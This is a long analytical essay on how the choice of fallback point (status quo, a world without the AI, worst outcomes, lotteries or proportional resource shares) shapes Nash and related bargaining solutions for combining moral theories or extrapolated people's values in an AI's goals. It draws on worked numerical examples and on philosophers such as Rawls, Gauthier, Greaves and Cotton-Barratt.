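### A better starting position becomes a better deal

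In the running example, suppose the status quo is worth 0.2 to P and 0.5 to Q, perhaps because the world already contains some of what Q cares about. If *t* is the chance of X, P's gain is *t* − 0.2 and Q's is 0.5 − 0.7*t*. Both parties accept any chance of X from 20% to about 71%. With equal weights, the Nash solution maximizes

(*t* − 0.2) × (0.5 − 0.7*t*)

The maximum is halfway between those limits, at about 46%, where the deal is worth 0.46 to P and 0.68 to Q. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same result if it measures each party's largest gain only over deals that neither would refuse. If it measures those gains over all the options, it gives a 47% chance of X.

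When the fallback was inaction, worth 0 to both, the Nash solution gave P 0.71 and Q 0.50. The projects haven't changed, and neither has anyone's view of them. P's fallback has even improved, but Q's has improved more, and P ends up with much less. In general, if the status quo is worth d_P to P and d_Q to Q, and the solution lies between the two projects, Q's utility from the Nash deal is

0.5 + 0.5 × d_Q − 0.35 × d_P

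So Q keeps half of any improvement in its own starting position. Extra weight doesn't easily make up for a poor starting position. With 60% of the weight, P has a 51% chance of getting X, and it would need all the weight to get back to 71%.

The relative utilitarian solution gives the same results as when the fallback was an even chance of Y or nothing. The worst-to-best version still chooses X, and the bargaining version still ends in a tie.

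### Is it fair to reward a strong position?

Economists and philosophers have argued about how to choose the fallback since the 1950s, mostly with real people in mind. Nash's 1950 paper took the fallback as given. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to parties who can threaten each other. Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two threats together determine the fallback. The parties then bargain from that fallback under the rule from the 1950 paper.

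Suppose Q could respond to a breakdown in a way that reduced P's fallback from 0.2 to 0 and Q's own from 0.5 to 0.4. Threatening to do so raises Q's utility from the final deal from 0.68 to 0.70, without Q having to carry out the threat. In this example, a threat benefits Q whenever it would lower Q's fallback by less than 0.7 units for each unit it lowers P's. However, a party may not want to carry out a threat that also hurts itself. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gives the theory a firmer foundation and extends it to repeated dealings, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem.

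The philosopher Richard Braithwaite brought bargaining theory into ethics in a 1954 lecture. His *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955) describes two neighbours who disturb each other. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and they need to divide up their evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their utilities as fractions, which are rounded here.

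| Who plays | Worth to Luke | Worth to Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke alone | 1 | 0.22 |
| Matthew alone | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.17 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0.11 |

Braithwaite assumes that Luke and Matthew will both play their instruments if they fail to agree. This is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew prefers it to silence. Matthew therefore has less to lose from a breakdown, and Braithwaite awards him 26 evenings of playing for every 17 of Luke's. This ratio depends on a common unit for the two men's utilities, which Braithwaite derives from the geometry of a parabola. Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, admires the attempt but doubts that the geometry would persuade the two men to accept an arbitrator's advice.

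The rules that need no common unit of utility also favour Matthew, but how much they give him depends on whether the fallback is noise or silence. The next table gives his share of the evenings, calculated from the utilities above with equal weights.

| Fallback | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Both play | 93% | 64% |
| Neither plays | 69% | 56% |

If the neighbours are already playing over each other every night, noise is the status quo and silence is inaction. Under the Nash rule, Matthew loses about a quarter of the evenings if the fallback is silence rather than noise. He still gets more than half, because Luke gets some enjoyment from an evening of trumpet.

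The philosopher John Rawls objects to the whole approach in *Justice as Fairness* (1958). He changes the instruments so that Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether anyone else is playing, and Luke is a violinist. Matthew now loses nothing if they fail to agree, so on Braithwaite's analysis it is fair for him to drum as often as he likes. "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness," Rawls writes. He doesn't dispute the mathematics as a description of how amoral egoists might behave, but he criticizes Braithwaite for starting from a particular case and taking everyone's preferences and relative positions as given.

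Rawls instead proposes that people agree on general principles before they know which disputes will arise, so that nobody can tailor a principle to his own situation. In a later book, also called *Justice as Fairness*, he adds that a fair agreement must remove the bargaining advantages that build up through history (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). Under that condition, the present distribution of wealth and power can't be the fallback.

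In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier kept the bargain, with a rule close to Kalai-Smorodinsky, but restricted what people may bring to it. Under his proviso, one person may not improve their own position by making another worse off than the other would have been in the first person's absence. A slave-owner therefore can't count his slaves' labour as part of what he would have without a deal. If Matthew didn't exist, Luke could play the piano undisturbed, so the proviso seems to rule out the noise as a fallback.

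### Which objections apply to value systems?

Value systems can't act, so they can't carry out threats. Nash's theory of threats therefore doesn't apply to the bargain unless the designer decides to simulate threats, and even simulated threats couldn't change a fixed fallback. However, if the people whose values the AI will extrapolate know that it will bargain from the status quo on the day it starts, they have a reason to seize land, money or power before then. Using the status quo from an earlier date, or a fallback that doesn't depend on who owns what, would remove that incentive.

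The objection to Matthew's advantage applies fully here, because his advantage doesn't depend on threatening anyone. It comes from liking noise better than silence, and a value system can have the same kind of advantage. Suppose factory farming is a catastrophe according to one moral theory and a minor fault according to another. If the status quo is the fallback, the first theory starts near its worst outcome and the second starts near its best. The first theory will have to make large concessions elsewhere to get the farms closed.

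This may be unfair to people. It is harder to see how it could be unfair to a moral theory, but the result is still odd. A theory's influence should presumably depend on how likely it is to be true, and it isn't less likely to be true because people have ignored it so far. If anything, we can learn more about what to change from a theory that condemns current practice.

Gauthier's proviso applies mainly when the parties are extrapolated people rather than moral theories, because it concerns what parties have gained at each other's expense. Much of what people own today goes back to conquest, slavery or fraud. To apply the proviso, the designer would have to decide which of these wrongs to undo and how far back to go. The parties disagree about these questions, so the designer would be settling part of their dispute before the bargaining began.

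Rawls's remedy suits the designer better than the parties. A designer can choose the fallback before knowing which value systems it will favour, much as Rawls's people choose principles before they know the cases. Choosing this early guards against picking a fallback to help a preferred value system win, but it doesn't tell the designer which fallback to choose.

A designer may have no reason to respect bargaining strength at all. Gauthier wanted to show that rational people would keep to the agreement, so he had to offer them more than they could get without it. Value systems can't leave the agreement, so a designer doesn't need to give them that incentive. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* similarly treats hypothetical agreements in social contract theories generally as a way of working out which principles are fair and beneficial to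 all, rather than as binding promises. On this view, there is little reason to choose a fallback that gives unfair results, even if it represents disagreement realistically.

The best argument for using a world without the AI as the fallback seems to concern practicality more than fairness. The people whose values are extrapolated can still refuse to cooperate. Anyone who expects to be worse off with the AI than without it has a reason to oppose the project, and may be able to stop it.

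### A gain for everyone, or for no one

*A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* gives a similar reason for seeking universal gains. davidad writes that engineers, governments and others need to feel good about the work and be able to cooperate without hiding their goals. He also believes there is an ethical obligation to propose large AI-driven changes that are "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". A Pareto improvement benefits some people and makes nobody worse off. He would let all stakeholders submit their own models and specifications, then look for a Nash solution with random dictatorship as the fallback.

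Cederborg objected that this would give fanatics enormous power, for the same reasons as any lottery over who decides. davidad answered that the winner could choose only among changes that make nobody worse off than in a world with no superintelligence. No winner could choose to hurt heretics, since that would make them worse off.

His proposal therefore has two fallbacks, one inside the other. Suppose the world without the AI is worth 0.2 to P and 0.5 to Q. If P wins the lottery, it chooses a 71% chance of X, which leaves Q at 0.5. If Q wins, it chooses a 20% chance of X, which leaves P at 0.2. An even lottery between these gives a 46% chance of X, the same as the Nash solution with the no-AI world as the only fallback. The lottery and the Nash solution also agree for unequal weights in this example, because the frontier is a straight line.

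In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that the restriction leaves the winner with no options. He claims that, among billions of people, any action by a powerful AI will make things worse for someone, and so will inaction.

He defends this claim in an exchange with the commenter who proposed the cakes. In his example, Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and is unethical if it neglects that duty. Bob would rather have no AI than let an unethical one determine the fate of the world. Dave is a heretic by Bob's standards and doesn't want to be punished. Punishing Dave leaves him worse off than he would be with no AI, while sparing him leaves Bob worse off by Bob's own standards. An AI that does nothing also fails to punish Dave, so inaction doesn't satisfy Bob either, and one such pair of people is enough to rule out every option.

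The same problem can arise without anyone hating anyone else. In another of Cederborg's examples, two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose, care about the same pile of stones. Builders took the stones from an older temple to make a newer one, and both temples are now gone. Intef thinks that any AI that can rebuild the older temple must do so, and Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. Each would rather have no AI than one that fails to do so. Either demand would be easy to meet, and hardly anyone else would mind, but the AI can't meet both, so at least one of them would prefer no AI. Ignoring hostile preferences, or even all preferences about other people, would not solve this problem.

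According to Cederborg, economists can call policies Pareto improvements because they implicitly leave out people like Bob. This does no harm in a debate about taxes, but an AI that gave every extrapolated person a veto could not leave them out.

The commenter doubted that Bob's veto would survive extrapolation. Heretics already go unpunished, so the commenter found it odd that Bob would object to an AI for not punishing them. The idea of heresy might also mean nothing to someone who knew the truth about the universe. The commenter put the chance that people like Bob would leave no universal improvements at about 20%. The commenter also thought that the AI might get around Bob's objection by creating a successor that could not punish anyone.

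Cederborg answered that Bob's view is a value, not a factual belief, so learning more facts need not change it. Bob compares two worlds in which heretics go unpunished, and he objects to the one where an unethical AI is in charge. To Bob, building a successor that can't punish is just another way of not punishing. Cederborg also stressed that extrapolation would have to change everyone like Bob, since a single exception among billions would be enough to cause the problem. He warned against designing the extrapolation to remove such views, because that would mean rewriting people's values to get a convenient answer.

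The commenter came to agree that the set is empty when the fallback is a world without the AI, and suggested changing the fallback to a world in which the AI exists but does nothing. Bob could then no longer object to the AI's existence. Cederborg replied with a variant of Bob who doesn't think a machine that never acts is in charge of anything, so he has no complaint about the idle AI but objects as soon as it acts without punishing Dave. The commenter found this variant less convincing than the original Bob.

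Changing the fallback to inaction makes a difference even if Cederborg is right about this second Bob. Once the AI exists, it can't bring about a world in which nobody built it, so if the fallback is no AI, an empty set leaves it with no instructions. But it can always do nothing, so with inaction as the fallback, the worst case is an AI that never acts. That is a safer failure than an undefined one, unless inaction lets a disaster happen.

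In the bargaining model, whether Bob and Dave can both gain depends on how they value having no AI. Suppose the only options are an AI that punishes Dave, one that doesn't, and lotteries between them. Bob values punishment at 1, no punishment at 0 and a world without the AI at 0.1. Dave values them at 0, 1 and 0.5. Both then gain from any lottery with a chance of punishment between 10% and 50%, and the equal-weight Nash solution sets that chance at 30%. If Dave fears punishment so much that he values having no AI at 0.95, no deal is possible. Both can gain only if the values they place on having no AI add up to less than 1.

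So any deal between these two includes some risk of punishing Dave. Reducing Bob's weight to one in eight billion would not get the risk below 10%, because the deal must still leave Bob no worse off than he would be without the AI. The weights affect only how the parties share the gains above the fallback, so even a party with very little weight can veto a deal that leaves it worse off than the fallback.

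Nobody knows whether extrapolation would leave even one person like Bob. davidad's original wording is less strict than a veto, since it requires only changes that come as close as possible to benefiting everyone. But the designer would then need a way to compare a small loss for many people with a large loss for one, and bargaining was supposed to avoid such comparisons. Cederborg expects that loosening the requirement would give the most power to people who are almost impossible to win over with concessions.

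## The worst outcomes or a share of resources as the fallback

Another possible fallback assigns each party the worst result it could get from the available options. A further one divides the resources among the parties in proportion to their weights and lets each party use its share alone. Neither requires a lottery or a judgment about what would happen without the AI.

### Everyone's worst outcome at once

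Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the combination of every party's worst result the "anti-utopia point". Often no single outcome could produce it, because the outcome that is worst for one party may be good for another. It can still serve as the fallback, since the calculation requires only a utility for each party from which to measure gains. In the running example, the worst result is 0 for both P and Q, so this fallback leads to the same deals as inaction.

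If the fallback is each party's worst outcome, no option can leave a party worse off than the fallback, so it never rules out a deal. It affects only bargaining strength. A party is in a weak position if some option would be dreadful for it, even if nobody would choose that option.

Abdullah's grant-making illustrates the problem. He has four applications, including the one to inject rats with random chemicals, and suppose he has equal credence in his two versions of utilitarianism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give these values:

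| Application | Counting all animals | Counting only humans |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Rat research | −50 | 0 |

Before the rat research arrives, the worst results are 10 for the all-animals theory and 0 for the humans-only theory. Eradication improves on these by 5 and 9. Each of the other two applications gives one theory no gain, so its Nash product is zero. Once the rat research arrives, the all-animals theory's worst result drops to −50. The next table shows how this affects the Nash product and the relative utilitarian sum, with each theory scaled from its worst option to its best.

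| Application | Product before | Product after | Sum before | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 0 × 10 = 0 | 60 × 10 = 600 | 1 | 1.86 |
| Vegan leaflets | 10 × 0 = 0 | 70 × 0 = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disease eradication | 5 × 9 = 45 | 65 × 9 = 585 | 1.4 | 1.83 |

Both rules switch from eradication to cash transfers, and allowing lotteries doesn't change either choice. The all-animals theory now gains 65 from eradication and 60 from cash transfers, so eradication is only about 8% better for it. The humans-only theory would lose 10% of its gain under eradication, so the rules choose cash transfers, its favourite. A proposal to hurt rats has therefore reduced the influence of the theory that cares about them. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves in the same direction, from a lottery between eradication and leaflets to one between eradication and cash transfers.

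Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the fallback at each party's worst result on the Pareto frontier only. Every other application is at least as good as the rat research on both theories, so the rat research is not on the frontier. The fallback then stays at 10 and 0, and Abdullah chooses eradication whether or not the fourth application arrives. Measuring each theory's range over the frontier fixes the same problem for the relative utilitarian sum.

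The repair is fragile, however. If the rat research were slightly more promising, worth 10.1 on the humans-only theory, it would be that theory's favourite and therefore on the frontier. The all-animals theory's fallback would drop to −50 again, and both rules would switch to cash transfers, even though Abdullah still wouldn't fund the rat research.

### How this fallback can reproduce the lottery

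Restricting the fallback to the frontier also changes the deal between P and Q. P's worst result on the frontier is still 0, from Y, but Q's is now 0.3, from X. If *t* is the chance of X, P gains *t* and Q gains 0.7(1 − *t*). With a weight of *p* for P, the Nash solution maximizes

*t*^*p* × (0.7(1 − *t*))^(1 − *p*)

The 0.7 scales every lottery's score equally, so it doesn't affect which lottery scores highest. The maximum is at *t* = *p*, so P gets X with a probability equal to its weight, as under random dictatorship. With equal weights, the chance of X is 50%, compared with 71% when the fallback is Q's worst result overall.

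Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Proposition 1 covers this case, as it does any two options that two theories rank in opposite orders. How much better one option is than the other according to either theory makes no difference, because with only two options, one is the theory's best result and the other is its worst.

The equivalence no longer holds when there is a good third option. Suppose one option is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt calculate that the Nash solution is the compromise whenever the first theory's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. So this fallback can give both parties more than the lottery does, and it doesn't require anyone to define the status quo.

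Using each theory's worst outcome as the fallback is dangerous when some options are terrible, though. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition under which a low-credence theory's favourite option is chosen with certainty. Suppose a theory with 99% of the weight prefers A to B by one unit, and a theory with 1% prefers B. If A is the 1% theory's worst outcome, B is chosen with certainty once the 99% theory's worst outcome is more than 99 units below B.

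The hostile 1% who want hell for everyone else can meet this condition. Hell is their favourite outcome, so it is on the frontier and the repair doesn't remove it. Suppose the others value heaven at 1, harmless control by the faction at 0 and hell at −100. With the worst-outcome fallback, the weighted Nash solution gives the faction all the resources. It gave them only 3% with the lottery as the fallback, because the lottery counts hell at a 1% chance, whereas the worst-outcome fallback counts it in full. When an AI can devise extremely bad outcomes, this is a strong reason to avoid the worst-outcome fallback for extrapolated people.

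### Spending separate shares

Kaczmarek and colleagues model their fallback on markets, where people own things before they start to trade. They give each moral theory a share of the agent's resources equal to her credence in it. A theory's representative can spend that share on anything the agent could buy, or sign contracts with the other representatives. The fallback is the outcome if they all spend their shares without signing any contracts.

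Two of the paper's three authors had already worked on the idea separately. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops a detailed version that includes ownership of both money and working time. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) informally sketches one based on how people bargain in ordinary life.

Their central case is Jane's choice between deworming and soup kitchens. If *d*% of her fortune goes to deworming, her gift is worth 100 + 4*d* on the first theory, in which she has 60% credence, and 500 − 4*d* on the second. Each extra percentage point for deworming adds 4 on the first theory and subtracts 4 on the second. Since Jane has more credence in the first, she maximizes expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to deworming.

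When each theory has a separate share of the budget, the first theory's 60% goes to deworming and the second's 40% goes to soup kitchens. This split is worth 340 on the first theory and 260 on the second. Moving money in either direction would lower one of these values, so there are no gains from trade. Any bargaining rule that leaves neither theory below the fallback must therefore accept the 60–40 split.

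In Jane's case, this fallback gives the same split as its main alternatives. As Lloyd points out, the weighted Nash solution also splits the money 60 to 40 if the fallback is the lottery or the worst outcomes, provided each theory values donations in strict proportion to their size. If the fallback were instead keeping the money, and that were worth 0 on both theories, the weighted Nash solution would give 65% to deworming.

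The fallbacks give different results when a theory is risk-averse. In Lloyd's example, a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change. The first theory values a donation to health at the square root of its amount, so 36% of the budget for certain is worth as much under that theory as a 60% chance of all of it. The climate theory is not risk-averse.

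| Fallback | Share for health under weighted Nash |
|---|---|
| Separate shares | 60% |
| Lottery over who decides | 50% |
| Worst outcomes | 43% |

Lloyd also gives half when the worst outcomes are the fallback, but the formula gives about 43%. Under the lottery, the health theory gives up money to avoid a gamble, which it doesn't have to do when it has its own share. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should cost it part of the budget, and avoiding that seems a real advantage of separate shares.

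### When separate spending cancels out

Ownership alone would sometimes waste the money. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme, or bed nets against malaria. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions of her savings that go to each, the results are worth

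10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* to total utilitarianism, and
−10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* to anti-natalism.

Each theory owns half the money. The table gives the value of the result, first to total utilitarianism and then to anti-natalism.

| | Anti-natalist half buys contraception | Anti-natalist half buys nets |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian half buys fertility | 0, 0 | 6.5, −3.5 |
| Utilitarian half buys nets | −3.5, 6.5 | 3, 3 |

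Each representative gets a better result by its own values if it funds its own programme, whatever the other does. But if both do this, the extra births and the prevented births cancel out and the money achieves nothing. Each would gain 3 from a contract to buy nets instead. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of situation an "Each-We Dilemma", because when each party does what is best by its own values, both get a worse result than they could have reached together.

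The contract is also the Nash solution. Separate spending is worth 0 to both, so the product of the gains is the product of the two formulas, which simplifies to

9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)²

This is largest when all the money goes to nets. Using the lottery, inaction or the worst outcomes as the fallback would lead to the same choice here, so the case shows that ownership needs contracts, but not that it is better than the other fallbacks.

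If Jane's credences are less even, the compromise is only partial. Suppose she had 80% credence in total utilitarianism. Separate spending would then be worth 6 to that theory and −6 to anti-natalism. The utilitarian representative would refuse to put everything into nets, because that is worth only 3 to total utilitarianism. But both representatives would still gain if they dropped contraception, gave fertility between 43% and 69% of the money, and gave nets the rest. The unweighted Nash rule that Kaczmarek and colleagues use gives fertility 56%, and the weighted rule gives it 64%.

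Lloyd uses a different rule because some moral theories treat risk in ways that the Nash solution can't handle. He lists the efficient deals that every party accepts. A party's satisfaction with a deal is the fraction of those deals that it likes no better than that one, and the rule picks the deal that makes the least satisfied party as satisfied as possible. In Jane's case, that deal is the midpoint of the acceptable range, also 56%. The rule can include theories that the standard model leaves out, but it needs a natural way to measure the range, such as dollars or hours.

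Plant considers a more extreme imbalance, in which one theory has £1,000 and an opposed theory has £1. The richer theory may reject a full compromise, and Plant expects the two to spend separately. But with utilities like Jane's, a small contract would still benefit both. The richer theory could move about £1.20 from its own programme to nets in return for the poorer theory also moving its £1 there. The richer theory would concede this much because the poorer theory's £1 would otherwise undo some of its work.

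### Things that do not divide

Jane's charities can use any amount of money, but P's and Q's projects may not be able to. If the projects can run at any scale, and half a project is worth half as much, separate spending with equal weights is worth 0.5 to P and 0.65 to Q, the same as a coin toss between X and Y. If instead each project costs 55% of the budget and is useless without full funding, neither party can pay for its project alone. The fallback is then worth nothing to either party, and the Nash solution is a 71% chance of X.

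If P's weight rises to 60%, it has enough resources to carry out X without Q's help, and Q doesn't have enough to carry out Y. The fallback is now X, so P gets X for certain. Nobody can measure the weights accurately, yet a difference of a few points may determine whether a party has enough resources for its project.

For a choice that cannot be divided, such as whether to push George in front of the trolley, Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the shares with lottery tickets, and the fallback becomes a lottery over who decides. Lloyd connects this lottery to proportional shares by holding a separate draw for each indivisible unit of a budget. As the units get smaller, the result approaches a proportional share. A theory with 60% credence will usually win between 50% and 70% of the budget if there are 100 units, and between 59% and 61% if there are 10,000.

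Careers are another awkward case. Plant imagines a student who has 40% credence that the priority is reducing existential risk and 60% that it is alleviating poverty. She could work on AI safety or in international development, and she also has money to donate. Splitting her career 40 to 60 between the two fields would probably make her ineffective in both. If her work and her donations mattered equally, she could instead work in development and give 80% of her donations to AI safety, keeping the overall split at 40 to 60. Lloyd's version allows such deals by letting theories trade working time for money.

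These trades require the bargain to include several decisions at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest including every plan the agent can decide on now. Jenny can settle her two choices together, but nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of a long life. The suggestion gives a reason to limit what the bargain includes, but the limit depends on the agent's abilities. An AI might be able to decide on much larger plans than a person can, and so reach different compromises between the same values.

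### Why should weight confer ownership?

A commenter on Plant's essay objected that the approach assumes proportional shares, when they should be derived from a theory of moral uncertainty. The commenter considered Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model more principled, because there credence determines bargaining power through the exponents, and a proportional division follows only in some cases.

Plant replied that if someone has 80% credence in a theory, it is fairly natural to think the theory should get 80% of their resources, and much less intuitive that it should get 80% of the bargaining power. He accepted that the best version of the approach is still an open question.

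The reply relies on the same intuition that the fallback was supposed to support. Lloyd offers more of an argument, which is that moral theories compete for limited resources, as people do, and a market can resolve such competition by giving everyone a fair share and then allowing trade. But trade can produce an efficient result from almost any starting point, including equal shares for every theory, so the comparison with markets supports the contracts better than the initial division. Proportional shares still need a separate defence, and the best one may be that many people find the resulting splits sensible. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that philanthropists already divide billions of dollars in roughly this way.

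Giving each value system a proportional share of resources is easier to defend for extrapolated people than for moral theories. Dividing an unclaimed resource equally among people is a familiar idea of fairness, and a value system held by 40 people out of 100 gets 40% because its holders do. A moral theory with 40% credence has no holders with claims of their own, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

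Ownership does limit how much a demanding theory can require. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe another George, who has saved for his dream car and could instead use the money to save a child's life. Common-sense morality permits either choice, but he has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must donate. If he maximizes expected choiceworthiness, even a small credence in Singer's view might oblige him to give everything, since both views permit donating. Under the market approach, Singer's representative controls only its own share of the money and has nothing to offer in exchange for the rest. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that George may donate either that share or all the money.

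This freedom conflicts with Pareto optimality, one of the Nash axioms they adopt. Common-sense morality is indifferent between the two uses of its share, while Singer's view strongly prefers the donation. Donating everything is therefore better for one party and no worse for the other, so the axiom requires it. To let George keep some money for his car, they have to make an exception to the axiom or assume that his common-sense representative slightly prefers the car.

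If credence is property, learning about ethics redistributes it. Plant worries that a theory's representative would resist any study that seemed likely to reduce its share. Lloyd answers that each representative is certain of its own theory, so it expects an infallible oracle to confirm that theory. In his example, two equally weighted theories can agree on a compromise worth 900 to each, but each would get 1,000 if the oracle put it in sole charge. Both representatives would therefore give up as much as 100 units to consult the oracle, the same amount that expected choiceworthiness recommends. One of them must be wrong, and the outcome is worth −1,000 by its theory's standard.

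### What a hostile owner can buy

Plant counts it as an advantage that an outlandish theory gets only a small budget. A theory with a credence of one in a thousand can spend a tenth of a percent of the money. This limit works well if the theory's projects don't affect the other parties, but it protects them much less if the projects harm them.

Suppose the hostile faction owns 1% of the resources, and that good and harm are both proportional to the resources spent on them. If hell for everyone is again worth −100 to the others, the faction can cause 1% of that harm with its share. Separate spending is then worth −0.01 to the others and 0.01 to the faction, the same as when the faction has a 1% chance of deciding everything. A bargaining rule that uses only utilities must therefore treat the two situations the same, so the faction gets the same amount for refraining, which is 3% of the resources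 under weighted Nash. Replacing chances with shares makes the harm in the fallback smaller but certain, and doesn't reduce the faction's leverage.

If the utilities are not proportional to resources, shares can be better or worse than chances as the fallback. A faction that needs 5% of the resources to do any harm can do none with 1%, so it has no leverage. But if the first 1% of resources is enough to do a tenth of all the harm the faction wants, the others' fallback drops to −9.01 and the faction's rises to 0.1. The weighted Nash solution then leaves the others about 70% of the resources, compared with 97% in the proportional case.

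One of Lloyd's examples of a market involves the same kind of leverage. Someone knows embarrassing things about another person's private life and wants to gossip. The other person may have to pay for silence, but only if the law permits the gossip. Owners in real markets can rarely do whatever they like with their property, and a designer could likewise forbid owners to spend their shares on punishment. The faction would then use its 1% for itself, and the others would keep 99%.

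The designer would have to say which spending to forbid. A ban on hostile projects needs a definition of hostility, and it wouldn't cover the programmes in Jane's second case, which are terrible by each theory's standards for reasons unrelated to spite. A ban on anything that another party likes less than leaving the money unspent would need no such definition, and it would stop both programmes but still allow the nets. But it would also give every party a veto over everyone else's spending, and a single pair like Bob and Dave could prevent anyone from using their share.

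## Checking whether the bargain yields a compromise

Plant describes two friends choosing where to have dinner. One prefers Italian food and the other Indian, but both want to eat together. They might settle on Mexican food, take turns, or give up and eat separately. They could also toss a coin, or the pushier friend could get her way.

A bargain between value systems can end in similar ways. To compare them, suppose P's and Q's projects can run at half scale for half the benefit, and a new project, V, is worth 0.8 to each party.

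| Result | Example | Worth to P | Worth to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party's favourite | X for certain | 1 | 0.3 |
| Division of resources | Half the budget for X, half for Y | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Lottery between favourites | Coin toss between X and Y | 1 or 0 | 0.3 or 1 |
| Middle option | V for certain | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Economists call an outcome that is one party's favourite a corner solution, and X is an example. Q gets 0.3 from X, but P has conceded nothing, since P would have chosen X anyway. Newberry and Ord define a good compromise as one that leaves every party almost as happy as if it had got its way entirely, and V comes fairly close to that.

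A division can fall well short of a compromise. Plant considers someone with 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong. This person might order a smaller portion of meat with some salad. That meal is still much worse than salad alone on the strict view, and only barely better than salad alone on the permissive view.

### The rules and fallbacks side by side

Without V and with equal weights, the chance of X depends on the rule and the fallback as shown below. The relative utilitarian column uses the version that measures gains over the fallback.

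| Fallback | Worth to P, Q | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash | Relative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0, 0 | 59% | 71% | 100% |
| Worst outcomes | 0, 0 | 59% | 71% | 100% |
| Separate shares, if projects need full funding | 0, 0 | 59% | 71% | 100% |
| Status quo or no AI, at the values used earlier | 0.2, 0.5 | 46–47% | 46% | Tie from 20% to 71% |
| Worst outcomes on the frontier | 0, 0.3 | 50% | 50% | Tie from 0% to 100% |
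| Lottery over who decides | 0.5, 0.65 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Separate shares, if projects run at any scale | 0.5, 0.65 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, 50% can also mean half the budget. The worst-to-best version of relative utilitarianism doesn't use the fallback and gives X for certain in every row.

Replacing the Nash rule with Kalai-Smorodinsky moves the outcome by about 12 points when the fallback is worth nothing to either party, and by at most one point otherwise. Changing the fallback moves the Nash outcome by about 25 points and the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome by about 13. So the choice of fallback matters more than the choice between these two rules. Switching to the relative utilitarian rule moves the outcome further than either change, at least when the fallback is inaction, because it takes the outcome to P's favourite.

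In principle, a designer can get a wider range of outcomes by choosing the fallback than by choosing the rule. If the designer named any lottery between X and Y as the fallback, every rule that leaves neither party below the fallback would select that lottery.

### When one party gets everything

In Proposition 3, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out exactly when the Nash solution is a corner for two parties and two options. They draw a straight line through the two options on the graph of utilities and extend it in each direction to the point where one party is at its fallback level. They then mark the point that random dictatorship would give if the two ends of this line were the parties' favourites. The Nash solution is the available point on the line closest to that mark.

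If the fallback is inaction, P is already at its fallback level at Y, so the line starts there. It passes through X and ends at an imaginary point worth 1.43 to P and nothing to Q. With equal weights, the mark is halfway along the line, at the same 71% chance of X as before. As P's weight grows, the mark moves towards the far end. It reaches X when P has 70% of the weight, and beyond that X remains the closest available point.

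The same condition can be put as an inequality. Suppose party 1 prefers option A and party 2 prefers option B, and that B leaves party 1 above its fallback. The Nash rule chooses B for certain if p₂/p₁ is at least

(u₁(A) − u₁(B))/(u₁(B) − d₁) × (u₂(B) − d₂)/(u₂(B) − u₂(A))

The first fraction compares what party 1 loses by getting B instead of A with what it still gains over the fallback. If B is far better for party 1 than the fallback, this fraction is small, and party 2 can win outright with little weight. The second fraction compares party 2's whole gain from B with how strongly it prefers B to A.

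For P to get X outright, the two fractions are 0.7/0.3 and 1/1, so P needs at least 7/3 times Q's weight, or 70% of the total. Q can never get Y outright, because Y leaves P at its fallback and the first fraction would have a zero denominator. This asymmetry arises only because Q sees some good in P's project.

The lottery fallback removes this possibility. If P has weight *p*, the lottery is worth 1 − 0.7*p* to Q, which is more than the 0.3 Q would get from X unless P has all the weight. Under this fallback, the bargain gives X a chance equal to P's weight. The status quo fallback, worth 0.2 to P and 0.5 to Q, rules out both corners, keeping the chance of X between 20% and 71% whatever the weights.

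A worse fallback does the opposite. Suppose doing nothing would let a disaster happen that Q values at −0.4 and P at 0. With equal weights, P would then get X outright. If Q valued the disaster at −6, P would need only 10% of the weight to do so. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt present the condition as a test for fanaticism, since it shows when a theory with 1% credence can determine the choice. They don't say whether real cases pass it, because that depends on the fallback. The test is easy for a designer to run, since it takes only two options, two sets of utilities and the weights, and it could expose a dangerous fallback before anyone relied on it.

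### Why weighted sums go to extremes

Under the relative utilitarian rule, P gets X outright if it has at least about 41% of the weight, and otherwise Q gets Y outright, so no weighting produces a compromise.

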